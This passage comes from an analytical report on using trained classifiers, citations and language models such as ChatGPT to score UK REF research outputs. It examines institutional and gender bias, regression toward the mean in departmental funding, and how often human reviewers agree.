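| ChatGPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the stronger institutions. Some reviews mentioned the institution openly, and one noted that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon University, "so that's a good sign". An author with 100 publications in top venues also tended to get higher ratings than one with none. Gender had smaller effects, which went in different directions. With MIT as the institution, ChatGPT-4o mini rated accepted papers higher under a woman's name in 10.0% of comparisons and under a man's in 7.8%, while the figures for Gemini were 12.5% and 14.7%.

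Whole-number ratings hide many small preferences. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also weighted each possible rating by its probability, as Thelwall and Yang did with REF grades. For Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, the share of ties fell from 94.2% to 4.8%. The stronger institution won 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one 26.6%. A win could be as small as 0.01 of a point, so these figures measure the preference's consistency, not its size. Even a slight preference matters for research assessment, because studies of REF articles use averages or probabilities to separate articles that would otherwise tie. If the models could see the authors' universities, the same technique would turn that preference into a difference in rank.

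The preference could also affect decisions. The researchers set a pass mark to match the conference's acceptance rate and compared ratings with and without author details. Of the papers that passed without author details, Gemini rated 17.5% below the mark when they listed a weaker institution and 10.3% when they listed a stronger one. Because adding any author details changes some decisions, the fairest measure of the institution's effect is the difference between these figures, about seven percentage points.

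This experiment mixes prestige with nationality. The weaker group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the researchers chose author names to match each country. None of the stronger institutions was in Africa. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing universities in the same state, and they found a clear but small penalty for low prestige. Part of the larger gap at the machine-learning conference may therefore be a bias against certain countries.

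Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B rated 330 economics papers on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance. The researchers compared anonymous versions of the papers with versions attributed to prominent economists, invented people, or one of six universities. All the models except Claude rated papers higher under the names of top male economists than when they were anonymous. The same three models favoured elite universities. The paper's introduction includes Claude in that finding, but its abstract does not.

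Because the economists were famous, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of gender from that of reputation. A model that rates a paper higher under a leading man's name than under a leading woman's may be responding to how often each name appeared in its training data.

All the models in these three experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. ChatGPT-5 mini and later models have replaced ChatGPT-4o mini, the only model that all three groups tested. Downloadable models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 remain available to anyone who has kept a copy. The size of the effects may therefore be out of date, but their direction was the same across models from several companies, so it is risky to assume without testing that newer models have no such preference.

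### What hiding the author's name removes

Leaving out names and universities removes all of these effects, provided that the model can't work out who wrote the paper. Howell and colleagues found that, before they changed the titles and abstracts of their ten papers, ChatGPT-4o mini correctly named who had written six of them, because earlier versions or press coverage had been in its training data. Such recognition seems rare for ordinary REF articles. The papers that a model does recognise are likely to be those that attracted the most attention, and authors at famous universities probably write more than their share of them.

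Hiding authors' names does not remove signs of their country from the research itself. Thelwall and Kurt gave ChatGPT only titles and abstracts, yet articles with Canadian first authors tended to score higher in all 26 fields. Articles from most of the ten largest publishing countries also tended to score higher, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no consistent advantage, so language is probably not the main reason. The differences may reflect research funding, or the model may give higher scores to the topics that richer countries study.

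Sometimes an abstract reveals the country directly. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores than Gemma 3 to articles that mentioned China, and Thelwall could not establish why. Deleting place names would hide the country but remove information that a reader might need to judge the work, and deleting the topic or method would leave nothing to score. Gender raises the same difficulty. Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT scored articles with male first authors slightly higher in most units even though it never saw their names, possibly because men and women tend to work on different topics and use different methods.

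## Shifts in the scores of departments and universities

Random scoring errors still move money between departments because they do not fully cancel out. Errors can only lower the grade of a 4* article and only raise the grade of an article below 3*. Departments with many 4* articles therefore tend to lose money and departments with few tend to gain it, even if the scorer treats every article alike and has no information about the departments.

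### How errors narrow the gap

In a hypothetical example, two departments each submit 20 articles. A department's funding score is the average of its articles' points, with 100 points for a 4* article, 25 for a 3* article and 0 for anything lower. A model assigns one of these three grades to each article, matching the panel's grade 70% of the time and giving each of the other two 15% of the time.

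| Department | 4* | 3* | Lower | Panel's funding score | Model's expected funding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67.5 | 55.9 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 32.5 | 36.6 |

An article that the panel graded 4* now earns 73.75 points on average (0.7 × 100 + 0.15 × 25) instead of 100. A 3* article earns 32.5 instead of 25, and a lower-graded one earns 18.75 instead of 0. Department A has mostly 4* articles and loses about 12 points, while B gains about 4, so the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to about 19. If they had the same number of staff and shared £1 million in proportion to their scores, using the model would move about £71,000 from A to B.

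The same error pattern has a simple effect on any department:

model's expected score = 18.75 + 0.55 × panel's score

The model keeps 55% of the gap between any two departments. Departments that the panel scores above about 42 lose points, and those below gain. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. The effect doesn't depend on the exact pattern of errors. Real models confuse neighbouring grades more often than distant ones, so suppose that the model's only error is to give a 3* to some outputs that the panel graded 4* or below 3*. A then gets 57 and B gets 34, a gap of 23 points.

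Chance also shifts each department's score by a different amount, and these shifts tend to be smaller for larger departments. With the first error pattern, the model's score for A would typically land about 8 points above or below the expected 55.9. If A had 200 articles in the same proportions, this scatter would be under 3 points, but the expected loss from regression toward the mean would still be about 12.

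A funder that knew the error rates could reverse the formula and stretch the scores apart again. But this would also multiply the chance errors by about 1.8, to roughly 15 points for a department the size of A, and it would be fair only if the model were equally accurate for every department.

### What happened with REF 2021 grades

In the main test, the trained classifiers predicted the grades of half of the 2014–18 articles. Thelwall and colleagues compared the predicted and actual funding scores of each university's submission to a unit. They focused on the eight units where the classifiers matched at least 65% of the panel's grades.

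Submissions with lower panel scores tended to gain from the model. The correlation between panel score and gain was between −0.5 and −0.85 in six of the eight units, all except clinical medicine and physics. Smaller universities also tended to gain in all eight units, but the correlations between size and gain were weaker, mostly between −0.2 and −0.5. This may be largely the same effect, since larger universities also tend to have higher grades.

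Part of these correlations would appear with any second scorer, even another panel. A department's panel score includes some luck, and a department that was lucky the first time will tend to do worse the second time. If two scorers spread departments equally widely and their departmental averages have a correlation of *r*, then:

corr(first score, change in score) = −√((1 − *r*) ÷ 2)

The correlations between the models' and the panels' departmental averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. If the models had changed scores only by chance, without narrowing the gaps between departments, the correlation between a department's panel average and its change in score would be about −0.41 to −0.22. Most of the correlations for weaker submissions were stronger than that, so the models probably did narrow the gaps.

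The shifts were largest in small submissions. In a submission of ten articles, the funding score falls by 7.5 points if the model grades one 4* article as 3*. On the articles the model graded, the scores of small submissions in most units rose or fell by up to 25%. The model graded only 31.3% of journal articles, because panel members would still have graded half of the suitable articles and all the unsuitable ones, including recent articles. The overall scores of small submissions therefore changed by up to 8%.

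These percentages appear to be points on the 0–100 scale, not shares of a department's income. The largest shift in a related test was 75%, which is the difference between a 4* and a 3* on that scale. If so, 8 points would be 16% of the funding of a department that scores 50.

Scores shifted less for larger submissions, but universities with more than 250 predicted articles in a unit still saw shifts of up to 6 points on those articles, or 2 points overall. The shifts were larger for the largest computer science submission. Across ten runs with different random halves, its score on the predicted articles shifted by 8 to 21 points, or 2.5 to 6.6 points overall. Thelwall and colleagues considered the shifts "much too large to be acceptable".

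Many universities also care about their rank, which newspapers publish in league tables. The researchers recalculated the rankings in 33 units, keeping the panel's grades for every output that the models had not predicted, including books. Almost every university changed rank in at least one of the ten runs, even in the units with the most accurate models and in those with few journal articles. Those that kept their rank tended to be large, highly ranked universities in units with few small submissions. The University of Wolverhampton, whose articles were not in the experiment, sometimes changed rank only because other universities' scores changed.

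### Why high correlations hide large shifts

In the twelve units with the most promising models, universities' total predicted scores correlated with their total actual scores at between 0.945 and 0.998. Thelwall and colleagues believed that these were the highest correlations reported for predicting REF results. A university's score can still shift a lot despite such high correlations, because large submissions have large totals however they are scored.

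Here are three invented departments, with totals that count each 4* article as 1 and each 3* article as a quarter:

| Articles | Panel's score | Model's score | Panel's total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

The model reverses the order of the departments' scores, so the scores have a correlation of −1. The totals have a correlation of 0.995, even though the smallest department's total falls by a third and the middle one's rises by half.

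The REF 2021 models were much better, but the same thing happened to a lesser degree. In mathematics, predicted and actual totals correlated at 0.984, but predicted and actual average scores per article correlated at only 0.664.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, found an even wider difference between totals and percentages in REF 2014. They counted how many of each department's articles were among the most cited 10% in their field and year, and compared that count with the department's number of 4* outputs. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for percentages. They also drew 1,000 random pairs of unrelated scores and multiplied both scores in each pair by the same random size. The resulting totals had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8.

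Correlations between averages avoid the problem of size, but they cannot detect regression toward the mean. A model that halved every gap between departments would correlate perfectly with the panel but would still move a lot of money. A good correlation also doesn't show which universities will rise or fall in the rankings. According to *Predicting Results of the Research Excellence Framework using Departmental h-Index* (2015), an index based on a department's number of well-cited papers correlated with REF 2014 results about as well as it had with those of the previous exercise, but it could not predict these changes in rank.

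This helps to explain why researchers disagreed about earlier studies of UK assessments, which often found correlations of around 0.7 between citations and panel results. Some thought this was high enough to consider replacing peer review, and others thought it was too low.

Traag and Waltman calculated how much a typical department's number of 4* outputs would change if citations replaced the panel. In biology, the totals from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, but the median change was 32%. The median change was about 12% in physics, 15% in clinical medicine and 16% in public health. Traag and Waltman estimate that in 2017–18 a 4* publication brought in about £10,000 a year and a 3* publication about £2,000. At those rates, a department with 100 4* outputs would lose about £96,000 a year if 12 of them dropped to 3*.

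Some physics departments would have seen their number of 4* outputs change much more than the median. Oxford would have had 22% fewer and Portsmouth 51% more. Aberystwyth would have had 255% more, though its number was small enough that chance alone could have doubled it. The direction of these changes mostly fits regression toward the mean, although St Andrews, another highly regarded university, would have gained 13%.

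Traag and Waltman still conclude that citations agree quite well with peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health, because a second panel would also have disagreed with the first. Since the REF has never run two panels on the same outputs, they simulated the disagreement and found that it would change a typical department's funding by 10% to 15% in many fields. Oxford's loss of 22% was outside the range in their low-uncertainty simulation, which ran from a loss of 14% to a gain of 9%. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about how much reviewers disagree. It also treats changes caused by a different panel as equivalent to changes caused by a different scoring method. The luck of a particular panel can help a department in one exercise and hurt it in the next, whereas strong departments would lose money every time under a scorer less accurate than the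 panel.

### Reading only half of the articles

Panels could save as much reading as they would with a model by grading a random half of a large submission and counting each grade twice. Thelwall and colleagues simulated this ten times in each of several units, mostly for universities with at least 200 articles, and found that a university's funding score could realistically rise or fall by about 4%.

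In clinical medicine, the model shifted scores less than grading a random half of the articles would. Thelwall and colleagues thought grading half would be better where the models were less accurate. Sampling theory gives a similar figure for the error from grading half. With 200 articles, of which 45% are 3* and 40% are 4*, a random half would typically misstate the funding score by about 3 points. With 20 articles, the error would be about 9 points, so grading half, like using the models, is unsuitable for small submissions.

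A random half is as likely to help a department as to hurt it, so most of the errors would cancel out for a university that submits to 20 units. The model's errors, however, would add up for a university whose departments are nearly all strong. If the two methods save the same time and have the same average error, the random half is therefore fairer to strong universities. It also gives nobody a reason to write differently or choose different journals.

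Active learning, in which people grade the articles for which the model's predictions are least certain, reduces the shifts. It reached the required accuracy in seven units. The scores of the largest submissions shifted by at most 2.6 points overall, in the worst of the ten runs for chemistry. Small submissions could still shift a lot. One in chemistry shifted by 14 points in the worst run because the scores of all its predicted articles changed by the difference between a 4* and a 3*.

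Weaker submissions and smaller universities still tended to gain, but the correlations were weak. Those for weaker submissions were between −0.45 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 units tested, and almost all were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The shifts were smaller largely because the models graded only 3,688 articles, less than 3% of the total, compared with 12,639 in the main test. Chemistry had some of the largest overall shifts, partly because the models graded 30% of its eligible articles and 10% in most of the other units.

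### Citation-based grades

The simulation that replaced panel grades with citation-based ones gave the same result by a different method. Thelwall and colleagues calculated each department's average grade from the panel and from citations, and correlated the panel average with the change between the two. Departments with lower panel grades gained in every unit when the journal's citation rate determined the grades, and in every unit but one when the article's own citations did. The exception is physics according to the results and the unit number, but chemistry according to the abstract and the discussion of causes. The effect was moderate or strong everywhere except in physics and clinical medicine.

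Simulated grades narrow the gaps between departments, even though strong departments get more citations, because these departments produce good articles more consistently than highly cited ones. Some of their best work attracts few citations, and a weaker department occasionally publishes a highly cited article. In subjects where citations are almost unrelated to quality, the simulated grades are close to random, so departmental averages are all similar.

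Because the simulation keeps the panel's share of each grade, a rough estimate of the damage is possible. If the errors are unrelated to the department, then:

gap after ≈ gap before × corr(citation grade, panel grade)

At the correlations found for REF 2021 articles, 0.02 to 0.57, strong departments would keep between almost none and a little over half of their lead. They would keep more if their reputation attracted extra citations to their articles, which would be unfair to weaker departments.

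Thelwall and colleagues caution that random tie-breaking alone might explain why the differences between departments shrank. Ties are very common with journal-based scores, because every article from the same journal and year has the same score. But ties can't be the whole explanation. Most strong departments still lost when article citations were used in well-cited fields, where ties are rarer, and the trained classifiers, which had no ties to break, also favoured weaker submissions.

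The researchers suggest a small correction for panels that use citations to settle disagreements. Where two reviewers disagree and the citations don't help, the panel could choose the grade closer to the department's average. This would offset some of the regression, but it would also mean judging an article partly by the department's other articles, which would disadvantage excellent articles from weak departments.

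### Would automated scoring entrench elite universities?

One might have expected the opposite, because several of the classifier's inputs, such as the team's publication record and the journal's citation rate, probably favour well-funded universities. Thelwall and colleagues describe the articles that the model would grade most confidently. A highly cited article by a large international team with a good record, in a leading journal, would probably get a 4*, and an uncited article by a single new author in a rarely cited journal would probably get a 1* or 2*.

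The classifier could use these clues and still favour weaker departments. It had learned from the panel's grades, so there was no general reason for it to score such articles higher than the panel did, and its errors narrowed the gaps. In the invented example, department B gains overall, but each of its four 4* articles has a 30% chance of losing that grade. If the model relied on track record, that risk would be higher for articles by little-known authors, and weak articles by famous teams would be the most likely to move up. Small universities can therefore gain on average while their best researchers are treated unfairly.

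The experiment also used articles written for human readers. Thelwall and colleagues expect automated scoring to encourage researchers to work in highly cited areas, in large successful teams and with prestigious methods. Universities with money and international contacts could adapt more easily, so the advantage for weaker departments might not last. Researchers cannot test these predictions with past submissions.

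The panel's grades may also favour elite universities. The evidence comes from a different part of the REF, the statements in which departments describe their strategy, staff, income and facilities. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* cites an analysis of 1,790 such submissions to REF 2014. Russell Group universities tended to get higher grades even after the researchers allowed for research income and size, and so did departments with a member on the panel. Reputation may explain the Russell Group's higher grades, but those universities may also have had better research environments in ways that income and size do not measure. If reputation also influenced the grades for articles, some of the money that strong departments lost in the simulations was money they should not have had.

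Researchers do not seem to have tested whether language models' article scores favour one type of university over another. Each department's average grade is public, so this could be tested even though the individual grades were destroyed. Thelwall has correlated departmental averages of ChatGPT's scores with panel results, but a correlation cannot show which universities would gain. Researchers could compare each department's rank by ChatGPT score with its rank by panel grade, and check whether the differences are related to the university's size, age or wealth. The public averages include books and other outputs as well as articles, which would make the comparison less accurate, so the best place to start would be medicine and the sciences, where such outputs are less common.

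Regression toward the mean should also affect a language model's scores, because the model makes errors too. The effect would be extreme if a funder based funding directly on the raw scores, because they vary so little. Converting the scores to grades in the same proportions as the panel's would restore the spread of grades within a unit, as in the citation simulation, but not the gaps between departments.

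The nearest existing test used the environment statements, for which each department has a single panel result, so researchers need no proxy. ChatGPT-4o mini scored 1,872 statements from REF 2021, and its scores correlated above 0.6 with the panel's in 27 of the 34 units. But its average score was above 3.65 out of 4 in every unit. In clinical medicine, it gave the top score to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave it to only four. A funder that used these scores would pay most medical departments at the same rate, and the panel's highest-rated departments would lose their advantage.

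The test also suggests how reputation could work the other way, because an environment statement, unlike most titles and abstracts, makes the university obvious. The researchers warn that ChatGPT may have learned favourable associations with high-scoring universities from its training data, including those universities' publicity about their REF results. The same risk would arise with articles if a model saw the authors' affiliations, as Howell and colleagues found when they changed only the university on a paper.

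ChatGPT also seemed to favour better-funded departments. The researchers looked at 29 statements in media studies and library science that ChatGPT 5 had scored 3.5 or less on average, and its reports listed limited funding as a weakness in all of them. One report described an income of £480,000 as modest for the department's size. Panels also tended to give higher grades to departments with more research income per head in REF 2014, so this tendency may partly explain why the model's scores matched the panel's. If so, richer universities would keep their advantage whether panels or ChatGPT did the scoring. They can also spend more on preparing their submissions, since newer universities have considerably less to devote to the REF, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*.

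## Differences by author gender

An automated scorer that never sees an author's name can still score women's articles differently from men's, because women and men tend to do different kinds of research. If it scores one kind lower than another, it disadvantages the gender that does more of that kind.

### How gender affects a score without a name

Kousha and Thelwall report that among UK academics, women outnumber men 3 to 1 in nursing and allied health, while men outnumber women 6 to 1 in electrical, electronic and computer engineering. The imbalance in publications is larger in some narrow topics. Women write 19 times as many articles as men on maternity and midwifery, and men write 12.5 times as many as women on geometry and topology.

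Differences between whole subjects have little effect in the REF, because each unit's articles compete mainly with each other. Differences within a unit are more important. Women are more likely than men in the same field to study people, use qualitative methods and aim at social progress. The effect on scores is easy to calculate:

gender gap = (share of women's articles using a method − share of men's) × (average score with the method − average score without it)

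If 30% of women's articles in a unit and 15% of men's are interview studies, and a scorer ranks interview studies 12 percentile points below other articles, women's articles will rank 1.8 points lower than men's on average. This happens even though the scorer treats men's and women's interview studies the same way. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether the interview studies deserved their lower ranks.

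Comparing women and men who do the same kind of work would remove this effect, but Thelwall and colleagues point out that a topic narrow enough for such a comparison will probably have too few articles. Researchers would need about 3,300 articles by women and as many by men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentile points. Even among whole units in Kousha and Thelwall's data, only clinical medicine, allied health, and psychology had that many of each.

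Citation-based scores can also have a more direct bias, because researchers see who wrote the articles they cite. Men may prefer to cite men, or may cite their friends, who are often men. The evidence for this is mixed. The largest study that Thelwall and colleagues describe found a small citation advantage for women in six of seven mainly English-speaking countries.

### Trained classifiers and citation-based grades

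Researchers have compared several kinds of scorer with the REF 2021 results, using the first author's gender:

| Scorer | Compared with | Units tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Grades of individual articles | 12 | No systematic shift |
| Article citations | Grades of individual articles | 34 | Women gain in 26 units |
| Journal citations | Grades of individual articles | 34 | Women gain in 25 units |
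| ChatGPT | Departmental averages | 34 | Men gain in 23 units |

Only ChatGPT moved articles towards men, and it is also the only scorer that researchers could not compare with the grades of individual articles.

Thelwall and colleagues found shifts within some units when classifiers replaced the panels, but no consistent advantage for women or men. Active learning gave the same result. Early-career researchers did not systematically lose or gain either, even though the classifier's inputs included the first author's publication count and the citation record of the best-cited team member, which might have put them at a disadvantage.

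These results are weak evidence that the classifiers were fair, since a classifier fitted to a panel's grades tends to reproduce any bias in them. By contrast, after REF 2014, statisticians at England's funding council predicted grades from citations and similar indicators, and found shifts towards men and towards established researchers in some units.

The simulation that replaced panel grades with citation-based ones gave women a small advantage. If neither gender had an advantage, women would gain in 26 or more units by chance about once in 700 simulations, and in 25 or more about once in 220. So the overall gain is probably real, but in almost every unit the difference was within the margin of error. Among the four main panels, the gain was statistically significant in the physical sciences and engineering with journal citations, and in the social sciences with article citations.

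Either citations slightly overstate the quality of women's articles or panels underrate them. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panels may give too little credit for value to society. Earlier research found that women's articles attract more readers than their citations would suggest. This implies that citations understate the quality of women's work, in which case panels must underrate it even more.

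The gain could also arise without citations favouring either gender, because scoring errors narrow the gaps between groups of authors just as they do between departments. If women's articles had an average panel grade 0.05 lower than men's, and citation-based grades correlated at 0.4 with the panel's, the gap would shrink to about 0.02 and women would appear to gain 0.03.

REF 2021's *Analysis of inclusion for submission, representation in outputs attribution and scoring* compared panel grades by the sex of the staff member the university named for each output. It estimated that women's outputs received slightly lower grades than men's across the whole exercise, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

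### Peer review and citations in Italy

Italy's research agency kept data linking individual papers to their authors and reviewers, which the REF did not. *Gender effects in research evaluation* (Jappelli, Nappi and Torrini, 2017) used the assessment results for about 180,000 papers from the 2004–2010 exercise. Researchers had to submit their three best papers, so universities could not leave out some staff, as they could in earlier UK exercises.

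Women's odds of a higher rating were 0.82 times men's. The gap shrank considerably but did not disappear when Jappelli and colleagues compared researchers of the same academic rank. Publication type, language, number of authors, international collaboration and maternity leave did not explain the remaining gap.

The agency also sent peer reviewers nearly 7,500 papers, a random tenth of those it had graded by citations and journal impact. Women's odds of a higher rating were 0.94 times men's under the citation measures and 0.80 times under peer review. If half of men's papers reached a certain class, about 48% of women's would reach it under the citation measures and about 44% under peer review. The gap was clearly significant under peer review but could not be distinguished from zero under the citation measures.

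Men made up 74% of the reviewers, but their prejudice is unlikely to be the main cause of the gender difference. In the wider set of peer-reviewed papers, women reviewers did not favour women's papers more than male reviewers did when assigning classes, though they did slightly on a finer scale from 3 to 27. Reviewers of both sexes could still share a bias, for example against methods that women use more.

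The sample leaves out the humanities, law and sociology. It also leaves out articles whose citations and journal impact disagreed, as Thelwall and colleagues note. It therefore cannot show which gender would gain from relying on only one of the two measures.

Abramo (2026), in *Sex bias in peer review and citation practices*, found a similar pattern in Italy's first national assessment, which covered 2001–2003. Women's publications did worse than men's in both peer review and citations, and the difference was larger in peer review. Counting citations over a longer period slightly widened the citation gap, which Abramo attributes to recognition attracting more recognition.

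Abramo concludes that citation measures are fairer to women than peer review. That would follow if women's and men's publications were equally good on average, because citation measures show a smaller gap between them. But if women had less time or money for research, some of the gap could reflect real differences in the papers, and peer review could be more accurate. Jappelli and colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that the remaining gap may come from earlier stages of women's careers and not from the assessment.

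### ChatGPT's ranking of 89,744 articles

In August 2026, Kousha and Thelwall published the largest test of a language model for differences by author gender. ChatGPT had scored REF 2021 articles from their titles and abstracts, without the authors' names. The researchers identified the first author's gender for 89,744 articles, 35,062 by women and 54,682 by men.

Men's articles had slightly higher average ChatGPT scores in most units, especially in health, science and engineering. Departmental averages were also higher for men in most units. The difference was generally larger for ChatGPT, although the sizes are not directly comparable.

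Kousha and Thelwall relied on rank gains over the departmental averages. Men's articles had higher rank gains in 23 of the 34 units and women's in 11. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the count alone is not strong evidence.

The tests within units are more convincing. Thirteen units had a statistically significant difference, with men gaining in 11 and women in two, clinical medicine and area studies. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 34 tests. However, most of the differences were small, and some are probably less certain than they appear, because the tests treat every article as independent although all the articles from a department share one departmental average.

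In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), men gained in 19 of the 24 units outside the arts and humanities, but women gained in six of the ten arts and humanities units.

Kousha and Thelwall first checked whether citations could explain the gender differences in ChatGPT's scores. Men's articles had a higher citation score in 21 units, but the average difference across units was only 0.023, on a scale where 1 is the world average. In health and the sciences, men's articles mostly had higher ChatGPT and citation scores. Women's articles had higher citation scores in economics, law, social work and sociology, so the differences in ChatGPT's scores do not simply follow citations.

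Kousha and Thelwall conclude that complex abstracts are not a likely cause of men's advantage. ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to abstracts that are harder to read, but women's abstracts were harder to read in 20 of the 34 units. These included most units in the social sciences, arts and humanities, where style should therefore have favoured women.

This conclusion is weaker for the physical sciences and engineering. In most of those units, men's abstracts were harder to read and men tended to gain from ChatGPT's scoring, so style could account for part of the difference. Comparing women's and men's articles with equally complex abstracts within each unit would show whether it does.

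Single-author articles provide another check, because the first author of a team's article may have had less influence on it than a senior colleague of a different gender. Among single-author articles in the social sciences, ChatGPT's scores did not clearly favour either gender. In the arts and humanities, women gained in nine of ten units, compared with six when all articles were included, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

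The medicine and science panels, where men's advantage was most common, had only 134 single-author articles by women between them, too few for this check to be useful. Single-author research may also be more theoretical and less complex than team research, so findings from it may not apply to teams.

The remaining explanation is topic and method, which Kousha and Thelwall consider plausible but did not test. ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to statistics and experiments than to surveys, and in some fields women do more interview research and men more statistical work. Clinical medicine does not fit this explanation well, because women gained there even though ChatGPT seems to score genetics higher than studies of patients in that field and women do more research on people. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing women's and men's articles that use the same methods.

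### How far the comparison with panels can be trusted

Some of men's apparent gains could come from the departmental averages, which hide any difference the panel saw between women and men in the same department.

Kousha and Thelwall suspect that averaging also explains why their data show higher citation impact for men, although the earlier simulation showed women gaining from citations. They conclude that this inconsistency undermines their comparison between ChatGPT and the panels.

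The two results can both be correct, though. Suppose the panel graded men's articles 0.10 higher than women's, and citation-based grades put them only 0.04 higher. Men's articles would still be cited more, but women would gain 0.06 relative to men from the switch. The citation scores do not depend on departmental averages, so the averaging cannot have changed which gender is cited more.

A better test would calculate rank gains for citations from departmental averages, as was done for ChatGPT, and check whether women still gained. If men gained instead, using averages would have reversed the gender difference found with real grades, and the ChatGPT result could be wrong in the same way. If women still gained, men's gains from ChatGPT would be easier to believe.

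The ChatGPT study's finding that men's articles tended to score higher in many units does not use the panel's grades, so it holds even without that test. It is much less certain that replacing the panels with ChatGPT would move scores towards men.

### What first names leave out

All the REF experiments with automated and citation-based scores inferred gender from the first author's first name. Kousha and Thelwall used a list of UK and US names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time. They dropped articles whose first author's name was not on the list, such as Sam or Pat, or appeared only as initials in the Scopus database. The citation simulation used a similar method with a 90% threshold.

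The losses were large and uneven. The published counts from the citation simulation give these figures:

| Main panel | Articles | No gender identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, health and life sciences | 22,470 | 22% |
| Physical sciences, engineering and mathematics | 23,526 | 40% |
| Social sciences | 20,150 | 17% |
| Arts and humanities | 3,832 | 13% |

The researchers could not identify the first author's gender for 52% of physics articles. Women's significant gain from journal citations in the physical sciences was therefore measured only for the 60% of articles whose authors had recognisable names.

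A list of British and American names is more likely to miss researchers whose names come from other languages. Thelwall and colleagues warn that this could introduce a bias related to ethnicity. For example, if the gender gap differs between authors with English names and authors with Chinese names, the results would not apply to everyone. Asian staff made up 15% of those submitted to the physical sciences and engineering panel, which had the highest share of unidentified authors, and 4% of those submitted to the arts and humanities panel, which had the lowest. The use of initials may also explain part of the difference in unidentified authors.

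The method also cannot identify non-binary authors, who are either left out or counted as women or men based on their names. It also assumes that the first author represents the article, which may not hold in fields such as economics, where authors are sometimes listed alphabetically. Such errors usually make a real gender gap look smaller. If a fifth of the articles in each group were assigned the wrong gender, a gap of 2 percentile points would appear as 1.2.

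### Disability, ethnicity and other characteristics

Thelwall and colleagues lacked the personal data to test whether scores shifted by disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and nobody appears to have tested this since for the scores that classifiers or language models give REF articles. Experiments that swap author names miss any effect that arises through a paper's topic or method.

Thelwall and colleagues describe how a classifier might disadvantage disabled academics. Someone with a visual impairment might write shorter articles, and someone who finds communication difficult might prefer to work alone. The classifier's inputs included both article length and number of authors. A human panel might also mark such work down, but a panel member could at least recognise that a short article was complete.

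The REF team's analysis of panel grades shows that researchers could test for such effects. The team matched 171,408 REF 2021 outputs to staff records held by the Higher Education Statistics Agency, which collects data from UK universities. These records include sex, age, ethnicity and disability, so the analysis did not have to rely on names. The team then estimated how each characteristic was related to grades in each unit of assessment, controlling for the others.

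No characteristic had a statistically significant effect on grades across the whole exercise, but some did in individual units. There were two significant differences between women and men at main panel level. The central estimate for staff with a declared disability was 0.07 of a grade lower, and their grades were lower in seven units. Outputs by Asian staff had significantly lower grades than those by white staff in seven units and higher grades in four. The overall difference for early-career researchers was zero.

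The data on religion and sexual orientation were too sparse, because many staff had not answered those questions. Gender identity was unknown for 73% of submitted staff.

These comparisons include only the work that universities chose to submit. Universities submitted 69% of eligible women, 81% of eligible men and 53% of eligible Black staff. They submitted an average of 2.00 outputs for each woman and 2.29 for each man. Scoring every submitted article fairly would not correct for the people and articles left out.

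In 2029, the REF team could repeat the analysis with automated scores alongside the panel's grades, while it still holds both. This would show whether replacing the panel changed scores differently by ethnicity or disability, without relying on departmental averages. Small changes would still be hard to detect for small groups. REF 2021 included about 1,070 Black staff, who averaged 1.86 outputs each, or roughly 60 outputs per unit. With the spread of grades used in earlier examples, the average grade of 60 outputs has a margin of error of about 0.2, so only a large shift could be detected in a single unit.

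## Whether automated scores are more consistent than human reviewers

The REF studies measure automated scores against a panel's grades, but a different panel would have graded some of the articles differently. Software can apply one standard to every article, which might make it fairer than a thousand reviewers with their own habits. Whether it does depends on how much reviewers disagree and whether the software's errors cancel out.

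### How often reviewers agree

The REF sometimes grades the same article twice because co-authors at different universities can each submit it. About a quarter of the articles in the 2022 experiment were duplicates of this kind. Within a unit, two grades for the same article matched 98.9% of the time, and in business and management they matched for all 2,112 duplicated articles. Thelwall and colleagues doubt that this reflects natural agreement, since reviewers of journal articles commonly disagree. Panels probably looked for discrepancies, or graded each article once and copied the grade.

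Different units gave the same article matching grades only 58.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that an article submitted only once would have received the same grade from another suitable unit about 53% of the time. Neither figure measures agreement between specialists in one subject, because units may legitimately apply different criteria.

To estimate how often grades within a unit agree without checking, the researchers used archaeology, which had the most duplicates of any unit that did not seem to have checked them. There, 86.4% of grades matched. The researchers call this a weak estimate, and with only 44 articles, chance alone could have moved it by about 10 percentage points either way. In art and design, which had 24 duplicated articles, only 66.7% of grades matched.

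Percentages like these include agreement by luck. Random grades in the proportions used in earlier examples, with 45% at 3\*, would still match for 37.5% of articles. Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the proportions above, 58.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.34 and 86.4% gives 0.78. A machine that gave every article a 3\* would match the panel for 45% of articles, but chance agreement would also be 45%, so its kappa would be 0. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores, so confusing 3\* with 4\* lowers it less than confusing 1\* with 4\*.

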